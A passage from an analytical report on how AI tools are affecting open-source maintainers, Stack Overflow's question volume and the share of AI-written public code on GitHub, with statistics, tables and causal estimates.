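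The maintainers were no better off. By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. About the same share were confirmed as in 2024, so the team had four to five times as many vulnerabilities to fix and other reports to read. Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. When he asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did. He calls the poll unscientific, and people who hadn't seen the trend had less reason to answer.

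curl refused all vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Issues and pull requests stayed open as usual, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl summer of bliss*. The project reopened on 3 August, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break possibly its best decision in a long while. The maintainers took time off, and the queue of open issues and pull requests on GitHub grew until they came back and reduced it to its normal size. But they also reviewed some of the waiting pull requests and returned to parts of the code they had neglected while vulnerability reports "sucked all the air out the room". So reports can reduce the supply of new code even when they contain none, by taking the time of people who would otherwise write or review it.

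They had not stopped newcomers from contributing, though. The early September curl release covered ten weeks, including the July pause, and had 43 authors, 29 of them new, according to the page that carries Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The October release, announced on the same page, fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity.

Reports kept flooding in after the break. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. More than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years fell below that threshold. The change is meant to let outsiders help assess reports, but it also gives attackers slightly longer to study minor flaws. curl already published its reports after dealing with them, so the change adds little text to the public record, but anyone can now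 join the discussion as it happens. Afroz and colleagues note that the Linux kernel has also moved duplicate AI-generated reports off its private security list.

### Valid reports, too many to fix

Some of the new reports come from AI companies. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model, and has used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It keeps a public ledger of the results.

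In November, the security company VulnCheck examined the ledger and argued in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic was overwhelming maintainers with findings of little importance. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public, marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Poireault (2026) also led with the gap between reported flaws and fixes in an *Infosecurity Magazine* article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

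The ratio of 217 to 37,966, about one in 175, does not measure the share of flaws that maintainers fix. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic reports only some of its findings to open-source projects, and that the ledger omits flaws its corporate partners find and quietly fix in their own products. He compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and concluded that only part of the criticism holds up. VulnCheck also sells security services, so it has an interest in the subject. But even on a generous reading, AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them.

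Experience at curl suggests what a typical batch may contain. The project signed up for Anthropic's scanning service in October and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong, since its suggested fix would have created the reported flaw. Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened.

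Handling reports of real bugs can still be a poor use of a maintainer's time. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find bugs no user has run into, by combining options in ways nobody would in practice. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote, and he was considering whether curl should leave the service if the findings remained this trivial. But he cannot dismiss the scanner altogether, because it also found the high-severity flaw that curl fixed in October.

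### Shutdowns, moves and forks

Jazzband was a cooperative that maintained 84 Python projects over ten years. All 3,135 people who joined could change the code directly. On 14 March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it would close, blaming first of all the flood of AI-generated pull requests and issues (Jazzband, 2026). He wrote that letting any stranger change the code was tolerable when the worst likely outcome was an accidental merge, but that he could no longer do it safely.

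He also acknowledges older problems. Every project transfer and infrastructure decision went through him. As early as 2017, people had questioned whether this could last, and he carried out almost none of the reforms he proposed in 2021. Projects had already begun to leave. AI may have determined when Jazzband closed, but Jazzband could well have closed anyway.

Jazzband's code is staying online for now. The group stopped accepting new members immediately but is keeping its GitHub pages up until the end of 2026 while projects move elsewhere. Several have moved to Django Commons, a similar group with five administrators. Leidel knows of no equivalent for projects unrelated to Django, such as pip-tools, which has 23 million downloads a month. A project like that could remain public with nobody to maintain it.

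Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, has restricted whole projects instead of contributions. In a vote that closed on 22 July 2026, its members decided by 358 to 144 to stop hosting projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI, OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reports. Codeberg gives cost as one reason. Some projects with one developer and almost no users use as much storage and automated testing as its largest communities, and a type of drive that used to cost €700 now costs €3,700. Codeberg also argues that people who generate single-use programs for themselves have less reason to improve shared ones.

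The rule is narrower than a ban on AI. Codeberg expects it to spare projects with an active community or a long history before AI, even if they have accepted some AI-generated contributions. Codeberg will probably tolerate small experiments too, and it plans neither a mass deletion nor automatic scanning. Another code host, SourceHut (2026), announced changes to its own terms in August, with similar complaints about projects that use a lot of computing and are then abandoned. Owners who have to leave can publish the same code elsewhere, so these rules may lower the share of machine-written code on the two sites without reducing the amount online.

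Some people may leave by choice. The programmer Ronacher finds Codeberg's rule vague because he could not say what percentage of his recent projects AI had written, and he predicts that people in the middle of the argument will leave. The Jazzband transfers have already happened, with AI as one of several causes, but they change who runs a project, not which site hosts it.

A dispute over AI could also split a project, with one side continuing from a fork. Even without a dispute, AI has made it cheap to copy a project. Stenberg describes two rewrites of curl in the programming language Rust that appeared in 2026. AI agents produced one of them in a few weeks for a reported $8,600, turning 185,000 lines of code into 340,000. He thinks this was possible because models had trained for years on curl's code, which has thorough documentation and thousands of tests. While the agents worked, curl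 merged more than 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks. Each such copy adds to the public stock of machine-written code.

### How many projects have closed

Cases like these can show that a problem exists and how it arises. The tldraw case shows how an AI-written issue can attract AI-written fixes for a bug that never existed, which no count of pull requests would have revealed. GitHub is considering letting projects require a linked issue before anyone can open a pull request. tldraw's experience suggests that this would not be enough, because the useless pull requests there all claimed to resolve an issue.

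Individual cases cannot show how often projects close, because maintainers who cope have no reason to announce it. Sources also repeat the same few examples. GitHub, Danjou, heise online, Jazzband and Afroz and colleagues all cite the end of curl's bounty, so someone who reads all five may mistake one event for a trend. Projects also close for different reasons. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* announces that the note-taking app's maintainers will close newcomers' pull requests without review because they have limited capacity. AI may have contributed to the shortage, but volunteers were short of time long before it arrived.

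Calculating the share of projects that restrict contributions would require a count across a defined set of projects. GitHub could count the repositories that use its option to limit or disable pull requests, but its announcement of the option gives no figure. GitHub concedes there that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith.

In March 2026, Afroz and colleagues chose 294 projects for their forecast from 355 candidates, excluding any that had disabled pull requests or issues, were archived, were too new or were not active enough. This gives a rough upper limit of 61 projects, or 17 per cent of the candidates, that had disabled pull requests. The true number is probably much smaller, since the 61 include projects excluded for the other reasons. GitHub had introduced the option to disable pull requests only the month before, and projects that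 advertise for newcomers are among the least likely to use it. The limit also doesn't account for a project like tldraw, which leaves pull requests enabled but closes them automatically.

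## The fall in Stack Overflow questions and what caused it

Programmers who stop asking questions in public don't announce it, so researchers have to infer diversion from the drop in public activity. Most of the evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008. Users vote on each other's questions and answers, and authors earn reputation points from those votes.

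### The monthly count

Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions with a public query tool, the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) lists these results from a query with data up to 24 October 2026:

| Month | New questions | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 | 100% |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT appears) | 109,120 | 53% |
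| December 2024 | 17,915 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 2% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 0.8% |
| August 2026 | 1,019 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 0.5% |

October had 808 questions by the 24th, which would put the full month at a little over 1,000.

Published figures for the same month often disagree, partly because the tool leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count shrinks as moderators and authors remove posts. In August, the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported 1,442 questions for July 2026. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) put July's total at 1,304 in mid-August, and KIberblick's October query found 1,175. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the true decline since 2014 is probably a little steeper than the table suggests.

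Counting an unfinished month as a full one can cause much larger errors. Uzwyshyn's *The Great Knowledge Worker Paradigm Shift* compares the 2014 peak with 321 questions in January 2026. Later counts for that January are 2,640 and 2,910, so the 321 almost certainly covers only the first few days.

Some of the differences remain unexplained. In August, PPC Land reported 3,314 questions for December 2025 and 1,076 for June 2026, but the October query found more for both months. New questions can't explain the increase because both months were long over by August, and deletions can only lower a count. Perhaps moderators restored some questions, or the tool's data were incomplete. The discrepancy affects whether the site seems to be recovering, since PPC Land's figures show questions rising by 34 per cent between June and July 2026, while the October data show them falling by 31 per cent. Either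 way, the site has lost more than 99 per cent of its monthly questions.

These figures cover only new questions, and answers, visits and sales can move differently. People can still read the site's roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers even if nobody adds to them. Visits are also hard for outsiders to measure. In *Insights into Stack Overflow's traffic*, Stack Overflow said that graphs circulating on social media were inaccurate because the company had made two privacy changes that affected how it measured traffic.

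The company's income depends less and less on the public site. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told ITPro (*If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, 2026) that more than 25,000 organisations use Stack Internal, a private version for companies. The company also licenses its data to AI developers. It could therefore prosper even if people stopped posting new questions and answers on the public site.

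### The decline before ChatGPT

The monthly count of questions fell by about 98,000 between March 2014 and November 2022, then by another 108,000 up to September 2026. Therefore, 48 per cent of the fall came before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, but the fall in questions began in earnest later. The busiest year was 2016, with 2.18 million questions, and PPC Land reports annual totals above two million from 2013 to 2017. The total was 1.76 million in 2019, recovered to 1.86 million in the first year of the pandemic, and fell to 1.34 million in 2022.

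Many programmers blame the fall on the site's treatment of beginners. Moderators and experienced users closed questions quickly, often as duplicates of older ones, and were sometimes brusque. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49 per cent met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score.

Programmers also had more places to get help. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions video and the Discord and Telegram groups that programmers began joining around 2020, where asking a question was much more relaxed. Its author thinks Stack Overflow failed to respond because it had stopped innovating. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer interviewed by ITPro, now usually looks in GitHub issues, where the people who wrote a library discuss its problems.

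Stack Overflow had also fallen out with its volunteers. The company dismissed two long-serving community managers in January 2020, after which more moderators resigned, according to Harvard D3's *Stack Overflow*.

In April 2020, three months after the dismissals, users asked 182,854 questions, about as many as in an average month of 2016. The quarrel therefore had little immediate effect on the number of questions, unless the pandemic hid it. People had complained about unfriendly moderation long before the number dropped sharply, so moderation may help explain their willingness to leave more than the timing of their departure. The rise of chat groups fits the timing of the 28 per cent fall between 2020 and 2022 more closely. But the evidence for all these explanations is only dates and programmers' recollections, and nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

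None of these moves counts as diversion, because the programmers were not turning to AI. But some had a similar effect on the public record. Anyone building a training corpus can still access a conversation in GitHub issues, but usually not one in a private Discord or Telegram group.

### A comparison with other forums

Stack Overflow was already shrinking, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) therefore compares Stack Overflow with four forums where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics,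 which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time.

The method, known as difference-in-differences, measures how much Stack Overflow changed after ChatGPT's release and subtracts the change on the other forums over the same weeks. If a holiday makes every forum quieter by a tenth, for example, none of that drop counts as an effect of ChatGPT. The researchers fitted the equation

log(*Posts*ₚₜ) = *α*ₚ + *λ*ₜ + *β* × *Treated*ₚₜ + *ε*ₚₜ,

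where *Posts*ₚₜ is the number of questions and answers on forum *p* in week *t*. The term *α*ₚ allows for some forums being larger than others, *λ*ₜ captures whatever affected all of them in a given week, and *ε*ₚₜ is noise. *Treated*ₚₜ is 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the other forums.

Using data from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, the researchers estimated *β* at −0.163. Since *e* to the power −0.163 is about 0.85, posting was on average 15 per cent lower than expected from the comparison. The reduction grew as more people started using ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. The raw number of weekly posts fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000.

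The 25 per cent figure combines questions and answers. The average effect on questions alone was a fall of about 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for all posts. The evidence for the fall in questions was also weaker, as it was statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Answers must therefore have fallen further than questions in those first months.

The estimate assumes that, without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would have followed the same path as the other forums. It held up when the researchers allowed each forum its own long-run trend and when they extended the data back to 2019. They regard 25 per cent as a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians used ChatGPT anyway. That is reasonable as long as nothing else affected Stack Overflow alone in the same months.

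The pattern across programming languages makes another cause less likely. Among 69 languages and related topics, posts tended to fall more for those with more projects on GitHub (correlation −0.45). Python and JavaScript had some of the largest declines. Models learn most about widely used languages, so we would expect this pattern if programmers were taking their questions to models instead. There is no obvious reason a dispute over moderation would drive away Python programmers in particular. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) cites a similar result from Wikipedia, where reading and editing declined more for articles that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers.

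del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their estimate beyond May 2023. Good models had become available in Russia and China, and they had improved at mathematics, so the other forums no longer showed what would have happened without AI. Stack Overflow still had tens of thousands of questions a month at that point. Most of the collapse since then has no causal estimate of this quality.

### Who stopped contributing

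The researchers summarise their findings as similar decreases among more and less experienced users. Their detailed estimates, which leave out the Chinese forum, are less uniform:

| Earlier posts by the author | Change in posts relative to the other forums |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

First posts fell the least, which the researchers considered a limited reason for optimism because communities need newcomers. But they acknowledge that Burtch and colleagues, who also studied Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, found a sharp fall in posts by new users. The findings may differ partly because Burtch and colleagues did not use the same comparison forums. If newcomers were also becoming scarcer on the Russian and mathematics forums, Stack Overflow's fall relative to those forums would be small even if its absolute fall was large.

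In *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation* (2026), Du, Li and colleagues studied whether newcomers stayed in seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. According to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), after ChatGPT's release, newcomers to the sites where AI answers best were a little over half as likely to stay for a year as they had been before. The number of committed regulars barely changed.

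This may explain why first posts fell only slightly. If people kept arriving but stopped coming back, first posts would hold up while posts by people with one to ten earlier posts would drop, as the table shows. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies cover different sites and periods. If it is right, the newcomers that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found encouraging often asked one question and left, so they would seldom have gone on to answer questions.

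Ching's *When Effort Stops Signalling* followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations left at an accelerating rate, as InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports. Less established contributors still tended to leave first, but their departures did not speed up in the same way. This seems to contradict the finding about regulars, but it concerns a change in the rate of leaving, so beginners could still have made up most of the people who left.

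His high-reputation users are also a different group from Du and colleagues' regulars. Reputation points accumulate over many years, so someone can have a high score from answers written a decade ago and rarely visit. Such a person might leave while the people who answer questions every week stay. The sites differ too, and a small community with a settled group of regulars may keep its experts better than one as large as Stack Overflow.

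Ching attributes the departures to "signal compression", meaning that experts get less recognition for their answers when anyone can produce an expert-looking one with AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues offer a simpler reason why experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. An answer brings its author less attention when fewer programmers visit the site, and this would be true even if no AI-written answers appeared there. Experts would leave under either explanation, so records of activity alone cannot show which is right.

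### Which questions disappeared

If AI had taken over only the repetitive questions, the loss to future models would be small. The evidence on this is mixed.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues judged quality by the votes each post received in its first five weeks. They found no significant change after ChatGPT's release. The share of questions with negative scores stayed flat, although it should have fallen if people had mainly taken their bad questions to ChatGPT. Duplicates cannot account for much of the fall either, since the researchers cite an estimate that they made up only 3 per cent of posts.

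Other studies examined the content of questions and did find a change. Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, found that the remaining questions had become more complex. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that Gallea found a similar result, with questions also better documented after ChatGPT appeared. Sharma and Li separated questions on familiar topics from novel ones, which combined areas of expertise in new ways. Posts on familiar topics fell by 13.4 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Seven months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions made up 40.9 per cent of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

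These results can both be true. Votes reflect how readers received a question, and a hard question on an obscure subject may attract few of them however good it is. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledged that votes could miss an increase in difficulty. So programmers probably kept their harder questions for other people, at least in 2023, even though scores stayed much the same.

The share of novel questions can rise while their number falls, if familiar questions disappear faster. Stack Overflow received fewer than 1,091 questions in total in September 2026, and 1,091 is 1 per cent of the number asked in November 2022. If at least 1 per cent of the November 2022 questions were difficult or novel, the number of such questions had therefore fallen by September 2026, whatever their share of the total. Few new questions would now get into a corpus like The Stack v2, whose builders dropped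 any with fewer than three answers.

### Answers written by machines

Stack Overflow also faced a threat closer to the AI slop that maintainers complain about. Users could paste a question into ChatGPT and post the output as an answer, perhaps to earn reputation points. The site banned such answers in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. The ban keeps out unwanted answers, but it doesn't stop people from asking ChatGPT their questions instead of posting them on the site.

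Enforcing it led to a dispute between the company and its volunteer moderators, who went on strike in June 2023 over the policy on AI-generated content. The strike ended on 2 August, according to PPC Land. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, counts monthly questions through the site's official API and warns that the strike and later policy changes are breaks in the series. He therefore argues against attributing the whole decline since 2022 to AI. But the strike can't explain the estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, because their data end in May 2023. It also can't easily explain why questions fell faster in 2025 than in 2023, because it had ended long before.

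None of these studies measures how many AI-written answers the site received. Moderators delete the ones they catch, which removes them from the public data, and the rest are counted as human work. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) gives the ban as one reason why Stack Overflow is suitable for studying human contributions, but the ban doesn't show how many users complied. If many AI-written answers escaped detection, human answers fell by more than the counts suggest. Monthly question counts would be much less affected, since people had little reason to generate questions with AI.

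Stack Overflow has since opened a separate site, Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents can share what they have learned and check each other's solutions. The site is in beta. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people were eventually creating agents there at ten times the earlier rate, with help from a ChatGPT plugin. Without the starting number, we can't tell much about the site's size from this increase, and it doesn't measure how useful the agents' posts are.

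### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community published *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated*, a post quoted at length in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The vice president argues that critics have mistaken a change in how people access knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge. The vice president concedes that developers visit less for simple questions, but says they report asking more advanced ones and using the site to verify AI's answers. Old answers also reach people through AI models trained on them, and the company has other products, including Stack Internal and the site for agents.

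The claim about verification comes from Stack Overflow's own survey of more than 30,000 people. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the company reports that 64 per cent visit the site less for simple questions, while 16 per cent visit more often to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before.

Checking AI's output could have become a growing use of Stack Overflow, because many programmers trust AI only up to a point. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48 per cent said they trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it. But programmers can also verify code by running it or reading the documentation, and those who visit Stack Overflow only to check an old answer add nothing new.

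The claim about advanced questions agrees with the research on what people still ask, but it describes only the mix of questions, not how few there are.

The company is right that its existing knowledge has not disappeared, and people still benefit from the archive when they get answers from it through an AI tool. But the monthly count measures how much people add to the archive, not access to it, and the company's reply includes no figure for additions. Additions matter because old answers cannot help with a library that came out last month.

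The other products don't fill this gap either. Stack Internal collects knowledge inside companies, where outsiders cannot read it. What agents write for each other may prove useful, but it is not human work. The reply is a fair defence of the company's prospects, which depend on things other than the number of public questions.

### How much of the fall is diversion

The number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and some further decline would have happened without it. The site received 969 questions in September 2026. As a rough estimate, it would have received about 82,000 that month if the monthly count had kept falling by about 7 per cent a year, as it did between the peak and ChatGPT's release. At the faster rate of decline between 2020 and 2022, about 15 per cent a year, it would have received about 58,000.

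| Part of the fall from March 2014 to September 2026 | If the slower trend had continued | If the faster trend had continued |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 48% | 48% |
| Expected afterwards from the earlier trend | 13% | 25% |
| Beyond the earlier trend | 39% | 28% |

Only the fall in the last row could be due to diversion, unless AI coding tools were already drawing people away before ChatGPT. So AI probably accounts for less than half of the fall from the peak. But it may account for nearly all of the current shortfall, since the site receives 98 to 99 per cent fewer questions than either trend would have predicted. Both can be true because the older decline removed questions from a much larger total.

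The last row may not all be diversion. The strike may have driven some people away for good, and others may have moved to chat groups. A forum with few people answering is also a poor place to ask, so a decline started by AI could continue on its own. Some questions also no longer arise, because when an assistant built into the editor writes the code and fixes the error, the programmer may not notice that there was anything to ask. These questions are missing from the public record too, although nobody asked an AI tool instead.

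Most of the fall in Stack Overflow questions is most likely due to people asking AI instead. Posting fell relative to other forums within months of ChatGPT's release, and it fell most for the programming languages that AI handled best. Reddit had no similar drop in that early period, which also supports this explanation.

The growing use of AI also fits the later figures. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. The annual number of questions fell by 41, 49 and 73 per cent in those years. In the 2026 survey, 70 per cent said they ask an AI when they need an answer. Survey respondents probably know the site better than most programmers do, so the figure for programmers in general could differ.

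Diversion therefore probably explains between a quarter and two-fifths of the fall since 2014, and most of the fall since ChatGPT appeared. The first estimate is only as reliable as the trends behind it. Stack Overflow had been losing users for years and might eventually have collapsed without AI, as *StackOverflow's LLM-Accelerated Decline* (Breunig, 2025) implies in arguing that chatbots finished off a site already in trouble. But it seems much less likely that, without AI, the site would have lost 99 per cent of its remaining questions in under four years.

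## How much public code is being published and who writes it

Programmers have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, but new code is arriving on GitHub faster than ever. The total supply of public code is therefore not shrinking, though the amount written by people could be, because machines write a growing share of it.

### Counts of new code

The latest counts come from GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that users and their tools made 34.3 billion commits in the year to 30 September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. They merged 1.3 billion pull requests, up from 402 million two years earlier. Growth was steepest at the end of the period, and September alone had 7.38 billion commits, more than a fifth of the year's total. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September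 GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub noticed activity picking up around June, as models improved and more agents ran in the cloud, but did not single out a cause.

The totals generally combine public and private repositories, and most of this activity adds nothing to public code. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* covers the previous *Octoverse*, in which 63 per cent of GitHub's 630 million repositories were public but 81.5 per cent of contributions went to private ones. For public projects alone, GitHub counted 1.12 billion contributions in 2025 and 2.5 billion in 2026. Commits across the whole site grew a little faster, so private work may be growing faster than public work, though commits and contributions are different measures.

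A longer series covers only publicly available projects. WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, shows commits rising from about 1.7 billion in 2019 to nearly 5 billion in 2025, an average of about 19 per cent a year. The growth was well under way before AI coding tools were common, and it sped up in 2024 and 2025. WIPO excludes automated activity it considers unproductive, so simple bots should not explain the rise.

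Developers are also still contributing to public code across borders. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* counts the pushes (uploads of commits) and pull requests that developers in one economy send to public repositories in another. These grew by 16 per cent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the second-fastest rise since 2020.

| Measure | Repositories | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
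|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions (GitHub) | Public | 1.12 billion (2025) | 2.5 billion (2026) |
| Commits (WIPO) | Public | 1.7 billion (2019) | Nearly 5 billion (2025) |
| Commits (GitHub) | Public and private | 12.9 billion (2025) | 34.3 billion (2026) |
| Merged pull requests (GitHub) | Public and private | 402 million (2024) | 1.3 billion (2026) |

Only the growth within each row means much, because definitions differ between rows and sometimes between years. The 2025 *Octoverse* reported nearly 1 billion commits for 2025, while the 2026 edition gives 12.9 billion for roughly the same period. Comparing the 34.3 billion with the older figure would wrongly suggest a 34-fold increase.

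Little of the growth seems to come from established projects. The 294 popular projects in the forecast for 2025 received only about 7 per cent more pull requests than expected. But users created a record number of repositories that year, more than 121 million.

### More commits than software

A commit can be a major feature or a corrected comma, and GitHub's counts don't measure whether the software is useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

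At the top of that range, programmers do more than twice as much coding for each release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those by people alone, which suggests that agents aren't just saving the same work in smaller steps. More of the new code probably goes into programs that nobody releases, or into versions that agents soon rewrite. Codeberg's complaint about single-use programs is consistent with more code going into unreleased programs.

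The flat downloads matter for training too, because users report faults, which leads to published fixes. A program without users can still add source files to a training corpus, but it is unlikely to produce the issues and reviewed fixes that model developers also collect.

### Counting what agents sign

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as commits that name an agent as co-author or configuration files with instructions for one. They estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of the projects had adopted agents. The adopters included mature projects and established organisations, in many programming languages. The same team gives a lower range, 15 to 19 per cent, for mid-October 2025 in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

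New projects use agents much more. Hora and Robbes cite a 76 per cent adoption rate from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), which also found that a large proportion of the sampled projects were built almost entirely by agents. Some users were extremely active, so a few people running many agents may account for much of the volume.

These rates are shares of projects, not of code. A project can count as an adopter whether agents helped write a handful of its commits or most of them, so the 76 per cent doesn't mean that AI writes three-quarters of the code in new projects.

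GitHub's own figure is closer to a measure of agents' share of output. More than 40 per cent of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March. There were 110 million of these in September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub describes the figure as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. About 87 per cent of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, against 79 per cent of the rest, so the agents' share of changed code may be higher than their share of pull requests. But the figure again combines public and private work, and the agent's draft may look very different from what a person merges.

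Companies report even higher shares for their own code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) quotes Google as saying in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Anthropic's chief executive as saying in September 2025 that Claude wrote 70 to 90 per cent of the company's code. Most of that code is private, so neither figure measures the share of AI-generated code in public repositories.

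### Recognising AI by its style

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of public code written by AI. They studied functions, blocks of code that each do one job, in open-source Python projects. They trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions from human ones by how the code was written, rather than looking for signatures.

To train the classifier, the researchers started with 4,000 functions they were confident people had written, many of them from 2018, before capable coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The two versions did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style. It used the words in the code, the comments and the way values pass between variables. Given one random human-written function and one random AI-written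 function, it would rate the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96 per cent of the time.

The researchers then corrected for the classifier's mistakes. Let *t* be the share of AI functions that it flags correctly, *f* the share of human functions that it flags by mistake, and *d* the share of all functions that it flags. If the true AI share is *y*, then

*d* = *ty* + *f*(1 − *y*), so *y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

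Suppose the classifier catches 90 per cent of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of human-written ones. If it flags 34 per cent of a sample, the estimated AI share is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30 per cent.

Daniotti and colleagues applied this method to 31 million functions from 80 million commits. By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1 per cent of the Python functions from contributors in the United States, up from about zero in 2020. The estimates for other countries were lower:

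| Country | AI-written Python functions, 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

The share of American code classified as AI-written jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which supports the idea that the classifier was detecting AI and not just a change in coding style. People who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41 per cent of their code, compared with 28 per cent for the most experienced users.

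These figures end just before coding agents came into wide use in 2025, and the share is almost certainly much higher today.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Signatures miss code that people paste from a chatbot without saying so, and *Agentic Very Much!* warns that a significant amount of agent activity remains undetected. Searches for signatures can also overcount, by matching text that no agent wrote or by counting the same repository several times.

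Editing makes it harder to separate human-written code from AI-written code. GitHub's 40 per cent includes pull requests that an agent drafted and a person largely rewrote, but presumably not those that a person drafted and an agent rewrote. Daniotti and colleagues considered only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80 per cent of the lines. This gave the classifier enough new text to work with, but it excluded the small changes that people make with AI.

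The classifier may also become less accurate over time, because it was trained on code from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and later models may write differently. Suppose that AI now writes 60 per cent of functions, but the classifier detects only 70 per cent of them instead of 90, while still wrongly flagging 10 per cent of human-written functions. It would flag 46 per cent of all functions, and a correction based on the old error rates would give an estimate of 45 per cent, missing a quarter of the AI-written functions.

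Human style can change too. Programmers who work with AI every day may start to write like it, which would raise the estimate. Daniotti and colleagues included some more recent human functions in their training examples to allow for changing habits. Retraining the classifier for 2026 would be harder, because researchers can no longer assume that a person wrote a recent function on GitHub.

### Whether people are writing less

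Human output can fall even while the total grows, as in this illustration with invented numbers:

| Illustration | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 units | 200 units |
| Machine share | 30% | 70% |
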